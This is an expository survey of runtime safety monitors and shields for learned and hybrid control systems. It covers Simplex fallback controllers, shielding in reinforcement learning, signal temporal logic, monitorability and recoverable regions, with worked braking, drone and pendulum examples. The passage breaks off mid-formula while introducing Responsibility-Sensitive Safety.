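# Safety monitors and shields for learned and hybrid systems, and the problem of deciding what they should check

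## What safety monitors and shields are

A safety monitor checks a running system against a stated condition and raises an alarm when the condition fails or is about to fail. A shield also blocks or replaces the action that would break the condition. Engineers attach monitors and shields to software-controlled machines such as drones, cars and industrial plant. The software often includes a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples are a neural network that steers, a perception network that finds pedestrians in a camera image, and a language model that issues commands.

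Both devices need someone to write down what to check. This starts with a safety requirement, which states what must not happen in the world, such as a collision. A device that reacted to collisions would react too late, so it needs a monitoring property, which is an exact condition on quantities the system can observe, such as distance and speed. The numbers in that condition (thresholds, margins, time windows, allowed risks) are its parameters. Researchers have found many ways to build a monitor or a shield from a given property, but how to choose the property and its parameters is far less settled.

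### Why guard a component while it runs

The older approach is to examine software before anyone uses it, which depends on the software behaving predictably. Goodloe, in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, notes that DO-178C, the guidance for certifying avionics software, makes no provision for systems that do not behave predictably at certification. A component that keeps learning from experience is one such system.

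Testing shows how a learned component behaves in the situations that testers thought of or happened to sample. It can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add a difficulty specific to neural networks. Testers can measure how much of an ordinary program they have exercised, for instance by counting the statements that ran, and each statement has a meaning. A single neuron has no clear meaning, so a count of activated neurons may be unrelated to the property being tested.

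Mathematical proof would close the gap, since a proof covers every input in a stated range. So far it works only for fairly small networks and narrow questions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reporting on a yearly contest between proof tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call the problem open. The largest network in that contest had 138 million trained weights, while large language models have billions. One team entered vision transformers, a common type of image network, but first cut them down to two or three layers, which left them classifying only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The tools had to determine whether altering every pixel by at most 1/255 of its range could change the answer, a much narrower question than whether a car will hit anyone.

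Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, list further obstacles: some proof methods cannot handle requirements that must hold indefinitely, and the methods need the network's weights, which the buyer of a third-party controller may not have. A proof finished at design time also does not cover hardware faults and human inputs that nobody modelled, as Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) point out for drones in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*.

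A shield avoids much of this because it treats the learned component as a black box. Its builder has to model only the parts of the world that matter to a few critical properties. But the guarantee is only as good as the model. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shield that can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly or protect against a dangerous state that the model marks as harmless.

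### Hybrid systems and mixed systems

A room with a heater and a thermostat is a small hybrid system, one that combines continuous change with discrete switches between modes. While the heater is off, the room's temperature drifts towards the outdoor temperature at a rate proportional to the difference between them. When the heater is on, it adds a constant amount to the temperature's rate of change. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Predicting the temperature ten minutes from now requires both the current temperature and the mode, because at 20 degrees the room could be warming or cooling.

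Larger hybrid systems are much harder to analyse. Many verification problems for them are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that computing the least restrictive shield is undecidable too. Practical methods therefore either handle only simple dynamics or produce a shield that forbids more than it must.

The thermostat has no learned components. A mixed system combines learned components with conventional software, such as an autonomous car that uses machine learning for perception and ordinary code for vehicle control. Confusingly, some authors also call mixed systems "hybrid", so the word can refer to how a system's state changes over time or to how its software was made, and the car is hybrid in both senses.

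### One control cycle

A controller repeats a cycle of sensing, proposing an action, checking it and acting. For example, a delivery robot might be rolling towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its controller runs ten cycles a second, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The robot needs 2 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration).

First the robot senses its state, and its range sensor measures the wall at 2.3 metres ahead. Next the learned controller proposes an action, say to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The proposal is then checked. If the robot accelerated for one cycle, it would cover about 0.2 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second, and it would need about another 2.2 metres to stop. The total of 2.41 metres is more than the 2.3 available, so the robot would hit the wall even if it braked fully on the next cycle.

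What happens in the last step depends on the device:

- A monitor on its own raises an alarm, and the robot still accelerates unless a person or another component responds.
- A shield replaces the proposal before it reaches the motors. One common rule, which *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) adopts for simplicity, is to pick the safe action closest to the proposed one. Here that is an acceleration of about 0.48, after which the robot has to brake as hard as it can from the next cycle on.
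- A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. The robot's would just brake. It can keep the robot safe only from certain states, in this case those where the distance to the wall exceeds the stopping distance, and that set of states is the recoverable region. For most machines, finding it takes real analysis.

Corsi and colleagues write the cycle in general form. In state x, the learned controller proposes an input u, the shield maps the pair (x, u) to an input u′, and the next state is f(x, u′, w), where w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch. The shield has intervened whenever u′ differs from u.

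### Observing and intervening

Humphrey and colleagues define runtime verification as detecting violations of specified properties while a system executes. Runtime enforcement also overwrites those violations so that the properties continue to hold. A plain monitor performs runtime verification, while a shield performs runtime enforcement.

Usage is looser than that and varies between fields. Goodloe counts a monitor that hands control to a backup as runtime verification. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls that arrangement runtime assurance and reserves the term for systems with a backup and a switching condition, so an alarm alone does not qualify. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), roboticists use "runtime shielding" for a filter that makes small changes to a controller's actions, while researchers in formal methods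 may use it for a controller that an algorithm has derived from a logical specification. In work on language models, a "supervisor" is often just an uncertified second model that criticises the first.

An observer can wait until a property fails and then report it, but an enforcer has to act while the failure is still avoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, before any sensor could register anything abnormal. An enforcer therefore needs some model of what the environment can do next, whereas an observer can work from the record of events so far. An enforcer also has to decide at once, because it cannot halt the environment while it computes.

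Goodloe warns that monitors can disrupt the timing of the software they check, and that several monitors may detect violations at the same time and trigger conflicting responses.

### Limiting the choice or correcting it

A shield can act before or after the learned component chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the component a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. For the robot at 2.3 metres, a pre-shield would allow every setting from full braking up to an acceleration of 0.48, while a post-shield would reduce the proposed acceleration of 1 to a safe value.

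Pre-shields and post-shields differ little mathematically. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from the maximally permissive strategy, which lists for each situation all the actions that still allow the system to stay safe. The list itself can be used as a pre-shield. A post-shield keeps a proposed action if it is on the list and otherwise replaces it with one that is.

The difference shows up in training, especially in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Over many trials, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible.

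Such an agent has to try actions, including dangerous ones, to find out what they do, so a shield is useful during training as well as afterwards. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that it can bias the learning signal, because when the shield replaces the agent's action, the reward results from the replacement. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by crediting the reward to the action that the shield chose.

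Adding a shield only after training can be worse than training with one. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two approaches on hybrid systems including a bouncing ball and a cruise control. Agents trained under a pre-shield learned near-optimal behaviour within its limits. Agents trained freely and given a post-shield afterwards could have learned an unsafe strategy, which the shield then kept overriding.

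Corsi and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for shields during learning and "post-shielding" for shields during deployment, regardless of whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action.

### False alarms, missed alarms and permissiveness

An intervention can be right or wrong, and so can the lack of one.

| | The system was heading for harm | The system would have stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
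| **Intervention in time** | Correct intervention | False alarm |
| **No intervention, or a late one** | Missed alarm | Correctly left alone |

In the robot example, changing the braking strength alone can move cases between the cells. Suppose the engineers cautiously enter a braking strength of 0.5 when the true figure is 1. The monitor then calculates a stopping distance of 4 metres and intervenes about 2 metres too early, so many of its interventions are false alarms. Now suppose they enter 1, but a wet floor reduces the actual braking strength to 0.5. The monitor intervenes only when the wall is little more than 2 metres away, which is too late because the robot needs 4 metres to stop.

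Permissiveness is how much safe behaviour a monitor or shield leaves untouched. The false alarm rate is related, but it also depends on the controller. A controller that never goes within 5 metres of a wall would set off no false alarms even from the over-cautious monitor. Avoiding missed alarms is easy if permissiveness does not matter. Schneider observes in *Enforceable Security Policies* that enforcing a stricter policy than the intended one never lets a violation through, and that the strictest policy forbids every execution.

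Designers of shields try to rule this out by requiring minimal interference. In the definition that Corsi and colleagues use, an intervention is necessary if, without it, some disturbance could have pushed the system out of the states where the shield's guarantee holds. The disturbance need not occur, so a shield can meet this standard and still make many interventions that look like false alarms afterwards. How often that happens depends on how severe a disturbance the model allows for, which someone also has to choose.

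### Where the ideas came from

The fallback controller grew out of a problem with software upgrades. In the 1990s critical installations commonly ran copies of a program on several computers and took a majority vote. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, saw a paradox in this, because upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing, while upgrading the majority brings the system down if the new version has a bug. Their Simplex architecture instead puts a trusted safety controller beside the new, complex one and lets the complex one run only while the plant stays within stated limits. For a demonstration, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran, even if they introduced bugs. They reported that the control could get better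 but not worse. Sha restated the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), and Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

The theory of what a monitor can enforce comes from computer security. In 2000 Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it just before it would break a policy. One such policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. A two-state automaton can enforce it. The automaton starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no transition for a send, so an attempted send ends the program. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose violations always occur within a finite number of steps. "The program eventually answers" is not a safety property, because a program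 that has not answered yet might still do so. Termination also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Physical systems have the same trouble with time, and halting many of them is dangerous. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) therefore proposed a shield that corrects a system's output instantly instead of stopping the system. They intended it for hardware designs too complex to verify, and illustrated it with a traffic light at a crossing. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have a phase of red before green passes from one road to the other. A circuit that always shows red would satisfy all three rules, so they also required the shield to change the controller's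 output only when necessary and as little as possible. Their algorithm produces shields that deviate for at most a fixed number of steps after an error. Humphrey and colleagues later found that no such shield exists for a drone mission, because once the shield has diverted the drone, the planner may keep issuing commands meant for its earlier position, and those commands may never match the drone's actual position again.

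Alshiekh and colleagues extended shields to reinforcement learning in a 2018 conference paper. Most early applications were in computer games, and those in robotics and driving are recent. The algorithms take the safety property as an input, so someone has to write it. Könighofer and colleagues describe a study in which researchers specified 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games.

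## From a safety requirement to a property a monitor can check

Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres from a stationary obstacle. A monitor has to trigger before the measured distance reaches 10 metres, and the requirement alone does not determine how much earlier.

The car is travelling at speed v. Between the alarm and the moment when the brakes take hold there is a delay r, during which the car covers v·r. It then slows at a constant rate b and covers another v²/(2b) before it stops. The monitor therefore has to trigger when the distance falls to

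10 + v·r + v²/(2b).

At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², this comes to 10 + 12.5 + 52.1, or about 75 metres. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², 62 metres is enough. If a wet road limits it to 4 m/s², the monitor has to trigger at 101 metres. The same requirement gives three different properties to monitor because the braking rate depends on tyres, load and road surface, none of which are in the requirement. A monitor set for 8 m/s² on a road that allows only 4 would trigger at 62 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second.

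### Five choices

To turn a safety requirement into a property a monitor can check, an engineer has to choose which quantities to observe, which condition to test, the condition's parameters, and the time window for evaluating it. The engineer also has to decide what the system should do when the condition fails, including when it may return to normal.

Sensors may not directly measure the quantities in the formula. A car has to work out its distance to an obstacle from radar echoes or a camera image, and its software has to decide what counts as an obstacle and whether it is stationary. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives a similar example from aviation. A barometer measures air pressure, and converting that to an altitude also requires the pressure and temperature at sea level.

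Sometimes a monitor cannot check the required property directly and must check a substitute. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a drone whose learned component looks for people at a landing site. No sensor on the drone can directly measure whether a person is present. Instead, for each box that the learned component draws in the camera image, the monitor checks whether conventional software found an object at the same place in a laser scanner's depth image within the last 200 milliseconds. This catches some false detections, but not people the learned component missed. The formula that matches the two images works only within a certain range of altitudes.

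A monitor can use the same quantities in different conditions. Instead of using the stopping distance, the car's monitor could use a simpler condition, dividing distance by speed and triggering when the car is three seconds from impact. For braking of 6 m/s², the two conditions agree almost exactly at 25 metres per second, where the car travels 75 metres in three seconds. At 12.5 metres per second the three-second rule is too cautious, because it triggers at 37.5 metres when 29 would be enough. At 35 metres per second it is unsafe, because it triggers at 105 metres when the car needs 130.

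Parameters can differ even when the requirement and the condition stay the same. Schirmer's thesis describes a project on cargo drones that have to stay inside an approved area. The project's monitor checks whether the latest stretch of the flight path has crossed the boundary, and if so it ends the flight. The engineers allowed a buffer of 400 metres beyond the boundary for aircraft that come down by parachute, and 1,200 metres for a gyrocopter, which cuts its engine and descends on a freely turning rotor. In simulation, a strong tailwind still carried some gyrocopters past the buffer. Schirmer sees two remedies, a larger buffer or a ban on flying in such winds, which would add a wind speed limit as another parameter.

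The time window determines whether a single bad reading can trigger the monitor. Sensors glitch, so Schwenger's example monitor for two speed sensors reports a disagreement only when their readings differ by more than 5 three times in a row. In a car that takes ten readings a second, waiting for the third reading delays the response by 0.2 seconds. At 25 metres per second the car travels 5 metres in that time, so the trigger distance has to increase by 5 metres.

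A badly placed window can also hide a failure. In another of Schwenger's examples, a barometer should deliver between 9 and 11 readings per second, and the monitor counts them once a second. Suppose 3 readings arrive in the first half of one second and 7 in the second half, then 7 and 3 in the halves of the next second. Both counts are 10, but 14 readings arrived in the one-second period between the two midpoints. To catch this, the monitor would have to store the arrival time of every reading, and nobody can say in advance how many there will be. RTLola, the specification language Schwenger uses, excludes such properties so that a monitor can never run out of memory.

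A monitor needs a separate condition for returning control after an alarm, such as an extra margin, a waiting time or a full stop. Suppose the car's monitor assumes braking of 6 m/s², but the car brakes at 8 m/s². The car slows faster than the formula predicts, so the safety condition holds again once the speed has dropped to about 16 m/s (57 km/h). If the monitor released the brakes then, it would return control at that speed to the controller that had caused the alarm.

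Aircraft need different responses in different phases of flight. Schirmer's examples are braking during take-off, opening a parachute during cruise and making a new approach during landing. Opening the parachute during the landing approach would be dangerous, so his example specification permits it only above 100 metres. The specification also checks that no two responses can start together.

Aviation standards only partly help in making these five choices. The industry standard ASTM F3269-21 describes an architecture similar to Simplex. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, 2023) reports that this and related standards set out what a monitor must achieve but not how to implement it.

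### Writing the property in signal temporal logic

Once engineers have made the choices, they need a notation precise enough for a program to evaluate. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common one. Its smallest parts are comparisons between a measured quantity and a number, such as "altitude ≥ 600". "And", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine them, and three operators add time:

- always[a,b] φ: the condition φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
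- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment in that interval.
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ becomes true at some moment in that interval, and φ holds up to then.

Without an interval, the operators cover the whole future. One flight rule for a NASA experimental aircraft required it to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. Schirmer and colleagues write it in a close relative of STL, and in the notation above it becomes

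always (command = take-off → eventually[0,40] altitude ≥ 600).

For the car, let the margin m be the distance to the obstacle minus the trigger distance. With r = 0.5 and b = 6,

m = d − (10 + 0.5v + v²/12),

and the monitoring property is always (m ≥ 0).

STL can also measure how close a run came to failing. This measure, called the robustness value, is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the distance from the boundary between the two. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) gives the example of a control signal that must stay at or below 1.1. A run that peaks just under the limit has a robustness of +0.048, and one that overshoots has a robustness of −0.198.

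The calculation follows the structure of the formula. A comparison such as x ≥ c has the value x − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. The robustness of the car's property is therefore the smallest margin in the run.

Take a car that approaches the obstacle while slowing gently, at 3 m/s², with one measurement per second:

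| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin if b = 8 | Margin if b = 6 | Margin if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 25 | 38.4 | 25.4 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 76.5 | 22 | 25.3 | 15.2 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 19 | 13.9 | 6.4 | −8.6 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 16 | 4.5 | −0.8 | −11.5 |
| **Robustness** | | | **4.5** | **−0.8** | **−11.5** |

The same three seconds of driving satisfy the property for b = 8, break it at the last measurement for b = 6, and break it from the start for b = 4. The original requirement, always (d ≥ 10), has a robustness of +28.5 on this run. A negative value for the monitoring property therefore means the car has used up its reserve, but the requirement itself may still hold.

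In the column for b = 6, the margin falls from 6.4 metres at one measurement to below zero at the next, one second later. If the car kept its speed through the half-second delay after that second measurement and then braked at 6 m/s², it would stop 9.2 metres from the obstacle and break the requirement. The delay r therefore has to include the time between measurements.

Because robustness is a number rather than a pass or fail, engineers can use it to search simulations for the worst case. But it can mislead as a measure of danger. It reflects only the worst moment, so a run that dips below the limit for a tenth of a second can score the same as one that stays there for a minute. And when a formula joins a distance condition and a speed condition with "and", robustness is the smaller of the two values, even though one is in metres and the other in metres per second. Measuring the distance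 in kilometres instead can therefore change which condition determines the result.

### What a finite run can decide

A monitor observes only the run so far, but a formula may concern the whole future. The monitor can report success if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, and failure if every continuation violates it. Otherwise it has to report "inconclusive" and keep monitoring.

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) sets out which formulas can get which verdicts. "Always (m ≥ 0)" is a safety property, the kind that Schneider's mechanisms can enforce. One negative measurement refutes it permanently, but no finite run can confirm it, because the next measurement might be negative. A landing confirms "Eventually the drone lands", but no finite run can refute it, because the drone might still land later. A monitor for this property would therefore never raise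 an alarm, however long the drone stayed in the air.

An "always eventually" property, such as "the rover keeps coming back to inspect tank 1", is worse still for a monitor because it requires infinitely many inspections. After any finite run, the rover might go on inspecting forever or never inspect again, so the monitor can neither confirm nor refute the property. Researchers call a finite run an ugly prefix if no continuation of it can produce a verdict. In the usual definition, a property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

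Engineers normally avoid properties that fail this test, but Ferrando and Cardoso argue that some are still worth monitoring in part. Their partial monitor has a fourth verdict, "give up". They build it from an ordinary monitor, which moves from state to state as events arrive. An algorithm finds each inconclusive state from which no sequence of events leads to a definite verdict, and marks it "give up". A monitor that reaches such a state can shut down and free its memory and computing time.

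Their example is a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Radiation may stay low until the rover measures a high or medium level. After a high reading, the rover must eventually move to decontamination. After a medium reading, it must keep inspecting the tanks forever. The partial monitor stops checking immediately after a medium reading. After a high reading, it continues checking and reports success when the command to move to decontamination is sent. This is useful, but the monitor still cannot report a violation if the rover stays in high radiation, because the property sets no deadline for the move.

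Schirmer's thesis describes another compromise, which adds the verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the rule that every request must eventually get an answer, the monitor reports "presumably false" while a request is waiting and "presumably true" when none is. These verdicts are more informative to an operator than "inconclusive", but they are the same whether a request has waited for a second or a day.

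Adding a deadline solves the problem more directly. A monitor can reach a definite verdict on "the drone lands within 30 seconds" after at most 30 seconds. But the deadline is a new parameter, and the original requirement may not indicate what its value should be.

Deadlines also make verdicts late. Suppose that engineers want to check the car's brakes with the formula

always (m < 0 → eventually[0,0.5] deceleration ≥ 6).

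When the margin turns negative, the monitor may have to wait half a second to find out whether the brakes have responded, and at 25 metres per second the car covers 12.5 metres in that time. Yamaguchi and colleagues give a procedure for rewriting such a formula so that it refers only to the past, roughly "if the margin was negative half a second ago, the car has braked hard enough at some point since". A monitor can evaluate the rewritten formula at each step from stored measurements, but the result still arrives half a second after the margin turns negative. Where early warning matters, the engineer has to find a condition that detects trouble early from present and past measurements, as the stopping-distance formula does.

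Some properties that a monitor can decide from a finite run still require too much memory to check. To check that every request gets an answer within one second, a monitor has to store the arrival time of each open request. Schwenger points out that no fixed amount of memory is enough if requests can arrive at any rate. A monitor can compute an average from a running sum and a count, but to compute a median it has to keep every value in the window.

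### A hierarchy of properties

The braking property covers one danger, but a whole aircraft or car needs many properties. Engineers who write them part by part can miss those that involve several parts. Schirmer and colleagues therefore sorted monitoring properties for autonomous aircraft into five levels. They took the lower three from established guidelines for developing and assessing civil aircraft and added the upper two for autonomy.

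| Level | What the monitor checks | Aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A single element, such as a sensor | The laser scanner produces a value every second |
| System | Several related elements together | Acceleration added up over one second matches the change in velocity |
| Aircraft | The outputs of several systems | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
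| Mission | Whether the flight is achieving its aim and still can | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G |
| Operation | The limits within which any mission must stay | When an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds |

The top level reflects a change in how European regulators treat drones. Under the risk assessment now used for many drone flights, an operation can be safe even with an unsafe aircraft. A drone that crashes once every thousand hours would fail ordinary certification, but it may be acceptable if it flies only where nobody lives. The safety argument then depends on the drone staying in that area, so the area's boundary needs to be monitored.

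The levels also help identify the assumptions behind a property. The car's stopping-distance formula assumes that the distance sensor is working (item level), that its reading agrees with a second sensor (system level), and that a brake command produces at least 6 m/s² of deceleration within half a second (the vehicle counterpart of the aircraft level). It also assumes that nobody drives the car on ice (an operational limit). Each assumption can become a separate monitoring property.

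The hierarchy does not help an engineer choose the numbers, however. The paper gives the climb rule with a limit of one second in one place and three seconds in another, both as illustrations.

Schirmer and colleagues also divide properties into four types. Temporal properties concern order and deadlines, and statistical properties concern averages and other summaries. Parametrised properties apply one rule to every item in a changing set, such as waypoints. Spatial properties concern places and distances, such as a requirement that an emergency landing site always be within one kilometre. No specification language covers all four types.

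The landing-site rule also shows how translating a requirement into a formula can introduce a wrong number. The paper's text gives the distance as one kilometre, but its formula uses 200 metres. A monitor built from that formula would raise false alarms whenever the nearest site was between 200 metres and a kilometre away. The formula is well formed, so a syntax check would not find the mistake. Schirmer's thesis has the correct figure of 1,000 metres.

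The thesis keeps the five levels and refines some of the examples. The laser scanner must now produce at least one valid measurement every second. The earlier version required only a value, which a broken sensor could supply. Schirmer also reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA used the hierarchy when they flight-tested a navigation system on a high-altitude research aircraft. This shows that engineers outside the original team found the hierarchy usable, but not that it led them to better properties.

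Two larger additions deal with writing properties down. The first is temporal behaviour trees, a notation for tasks with several stages. Robot programmers often describe a task as a tree of steps, and Schirmer attaches an STL formula to each step. For a drone landing on a ship, the steps are to move into position behind the ship, stay there, move above the landing point and descend. The formula for the second step might require the drone to stay within 2 metres of a point 20 metres behind the ship for five time steps. The tree can express some properties that STL over finite runs cannot, and after a test flight an algorithm can identify which step went wrong.

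The second addition is a tool that looks for errors in the specifications themselves. Engineers add assumptions about the inputs and assertions about what the monitor's outputs must satisfy, and the tool tries to prove that the assertions follow. Schirmer and his co-authors applied it to ten avionics specifications based on interviews with engineers. They had already tested the specifications on flight logs and in simulation and believed them correct. The tool found errors in four of them and a questionable case in a fifth, where two sensors could each count as the more trustworthy one. In one specification, a monitor meant to warn at 50%, 25% and 10% of remaining fuel calculated the fuel consumed instead, so a full tank counted as 0%. The tool found this because an engineer had asserted that a fuel warning, once triggered, must stay on. It cannot find an error that violates no assertion,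 so it would accept a final warning mistakenly set at 1% instead of 10%.

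## Monitors for hybrid systems: recoverable regions, proofs and automata

The stopping-distance formula was enough for a car that brakes at a constant rate, but few machines are that simple. Whether a controller can save a falling pole, for instance, depends on several angles and speeds. Researchers have three main ways to derive a monitoring property from such a machine's equations of motion. They can estimate the recoverable region of a fallback controller, prove a control rule safe and turn the proof into a run-time check, or write the property as a small hybrid system. The designer still has to choose some numbers in all three. Researchers can also divide the possible states into a grid and compute a shield over its cells, as the next section explains.

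### The states a fallback controller can recover

The Simplex architecture has to switch to the trusted controller before the system leaves the recoverable region. The switching rule therefore depends on what the trusted controller can do, not on how the complex one works. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) derives such a rule for a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. A small neural network normally drives the motor to keep the pole upright. The fallback is a textbook controller that sets the motor's voltage from a weighted sum of the arm's angle, the pole's angle and the speeds at which the two angles change. These four quantities make up the state x.

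No formula gives the exact region from which the fallback can bring the pole back to rest upright, so Nesti and colleagues looked for an ellipsoid that fits inside it. They write the ellipsoid as

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a 4 × 4 table of weights. The expression xᵀPx multiplies the four quantities together in pairs, weights each product and adds them all up. The result is a single number, which is 0 when the pole stands still and upright and 1 at the surface of the ellipsoid.

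Suppose only the pole's lean and speed mattered, and the score were (lean/10)² + (speed/40)², in degrees and degrees per second. A motionless pole leaning 6 degrees would score 0.36. At the same lean and a speed of 36 degrees per second, it would score 1.17, which is outside the region. A full table of weights can also include a term for lean multiplied by speed, so that a pole falling further scores higher than one swinging back at the same lean and speed.

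The designer chooses P so that xᵀPx keeps shrinking while the fallback is in control, as the energy of a swing shrinks through friction. If xᵀPx shrinks everywhere inside the ellipsoid, a state that starts inside can never leave and ends up at the centre. Many ellipsoids pass this test, and an optimisation program picks the one with the largest volume. Once the designer has chosen a fallback controller and a model of the pendulum, the switching condition can be calculated. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and takes less than half a microsecond to compute xᵀPx.

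If the monitor handed the pole back as soon as the number fell below 1, the two controllers could alternate rapidly. Nesti and colleagues therefore return control only below 0.1, a threshold they chose empirically. Since the number grows with the square of the distance from the centre, the state has to come back to about a third of the way from the centre to the boundary. In the simplified version, the network would lose control of a motionless pole at a lean of 10 degrees and regain it at 3.2 degrees. A threshold of 0.05 or 0.2 would fit the mathematics equally well. The choice affects how long the fallback stays in charge and how often the controllers switch.

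The mathematics applies to the model, and a real pendulum has slightly different masses, lengths and friction. The dangerous error is classing an unsafe state as safe, because the monitor would then switch too late. To look for such states, Nesti and colleagues simulated the fallback several times from a grid of points on the ellipsoid's surface, varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found none, though they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. They do not explain why 5% is enough to cover the difference between the model and their pendulum. If they had found unsafe states, they would have shrunk the ellipsoid by lowering the limit from 1, which would have given them another parameter to choose.

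Nesti and colleagues also point out a gap in their guarantee. The monitor checks the present state, but one bad command could carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to outside the recoverable region before the next check. A sound monitor therefore has to predict the next state and check that instead. They left the prediction out because computing time was short, such an ellipsoid usually lies well inside the true recoverable region, and no such jump occurred in their experiments. The second reason is plausible, but they did not test it, because they sampled the surface of the ellipsoid and not the states just beyond it that a bad command could reach. Sampling a slightly larger ellipsoid would have tested it directly.

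When the equations are too complex for an ellipsoid, a designer can train a neural network to estimate the boundary, but then needs statistical tests to find out how far to trust it. Nesti and colleagues used a simpler method for their second machine, a small rover that drives itself along a corridor. Its wheels slide on the smooth floor, which makes its braking hard to predict. The monitor uses a laser scanner to measure distances straight ahead and at 45 degrees to either side, and divides the space around the rover into three zones. It limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle is in the outermost zone, and to 1 metre per second when one is in the middle zone. If an obstacle is in the innermost zone, the monitor stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The researchers found the speed limits by experiment. When they tested the zones by sending the rover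 towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres per second, it stopped in time.

They made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false alarms. They justify this partly by noting that the neural network cannot command more than 1 metre per second. The safety argument for the side zones therefore relies on a property of the network, which is the component the monitor is meant to guard against. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's output, the zones slowed the rover in the bends and it still reached the end of the course. This result is reassuring, but they tested only one course at one speed.

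### Conditions extracted from proofs

A proof can provide both the condition to monitor and the justification for it. Differential dynamic logic describes a hybrid system as a program that repeatedly alternates between a controller's choice and a period of motion. Its formulas can state that a condition holds after every possible run, however long. Researchers write the proofs with KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step.

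Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simplified example. A car at position p must stay at positive positions, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The monitor's condition emerges in three steps:

1. The designer writes down a loose controller that may choose any velocity for which p + Tv > 0.
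2. The designer proves it safe. If p is positive now, it is still positive after at most T seconds at the chosen velocity, so the same argument applies to the next cycle and to every later one.
3. A method called ModelPlex turns the loose controller into a formula about the values before and after a decision. Here the formula requires that the decision leave the position unchanged, that the new velocity satisfy p + Tv > 0, and that the clock restart.

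With p = 3 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, the monitor accepts a velocity of −5 metres per second, because 3 − 2.5 is positive, and rejects −7, because 3 − 3.5 is negative. If every decision passes, the safety proof covers the real controller, even if it is a neural network. A designer can use the same formula to trigger a fallback, to pick the network's highest-ranked safe action, or to prove before deployment that the network always satisfies it.

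In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch contrasts the proof-based approach with signal temporal logic, where engineers must carefully write predictive conditions by hand. In the proof-based approach, they state what must never happen and how the system moves, and derive the predictive condition through the proof. A designer who got the condition wrong could not finish the proof. This removes one source of error from the translation described in the previous section, but the designer must still supply the model of motion and its parameters.

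A more realistic case is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules on which Mobileye bases its self-driving car. It defines a safe distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂), or zero if this is negative.

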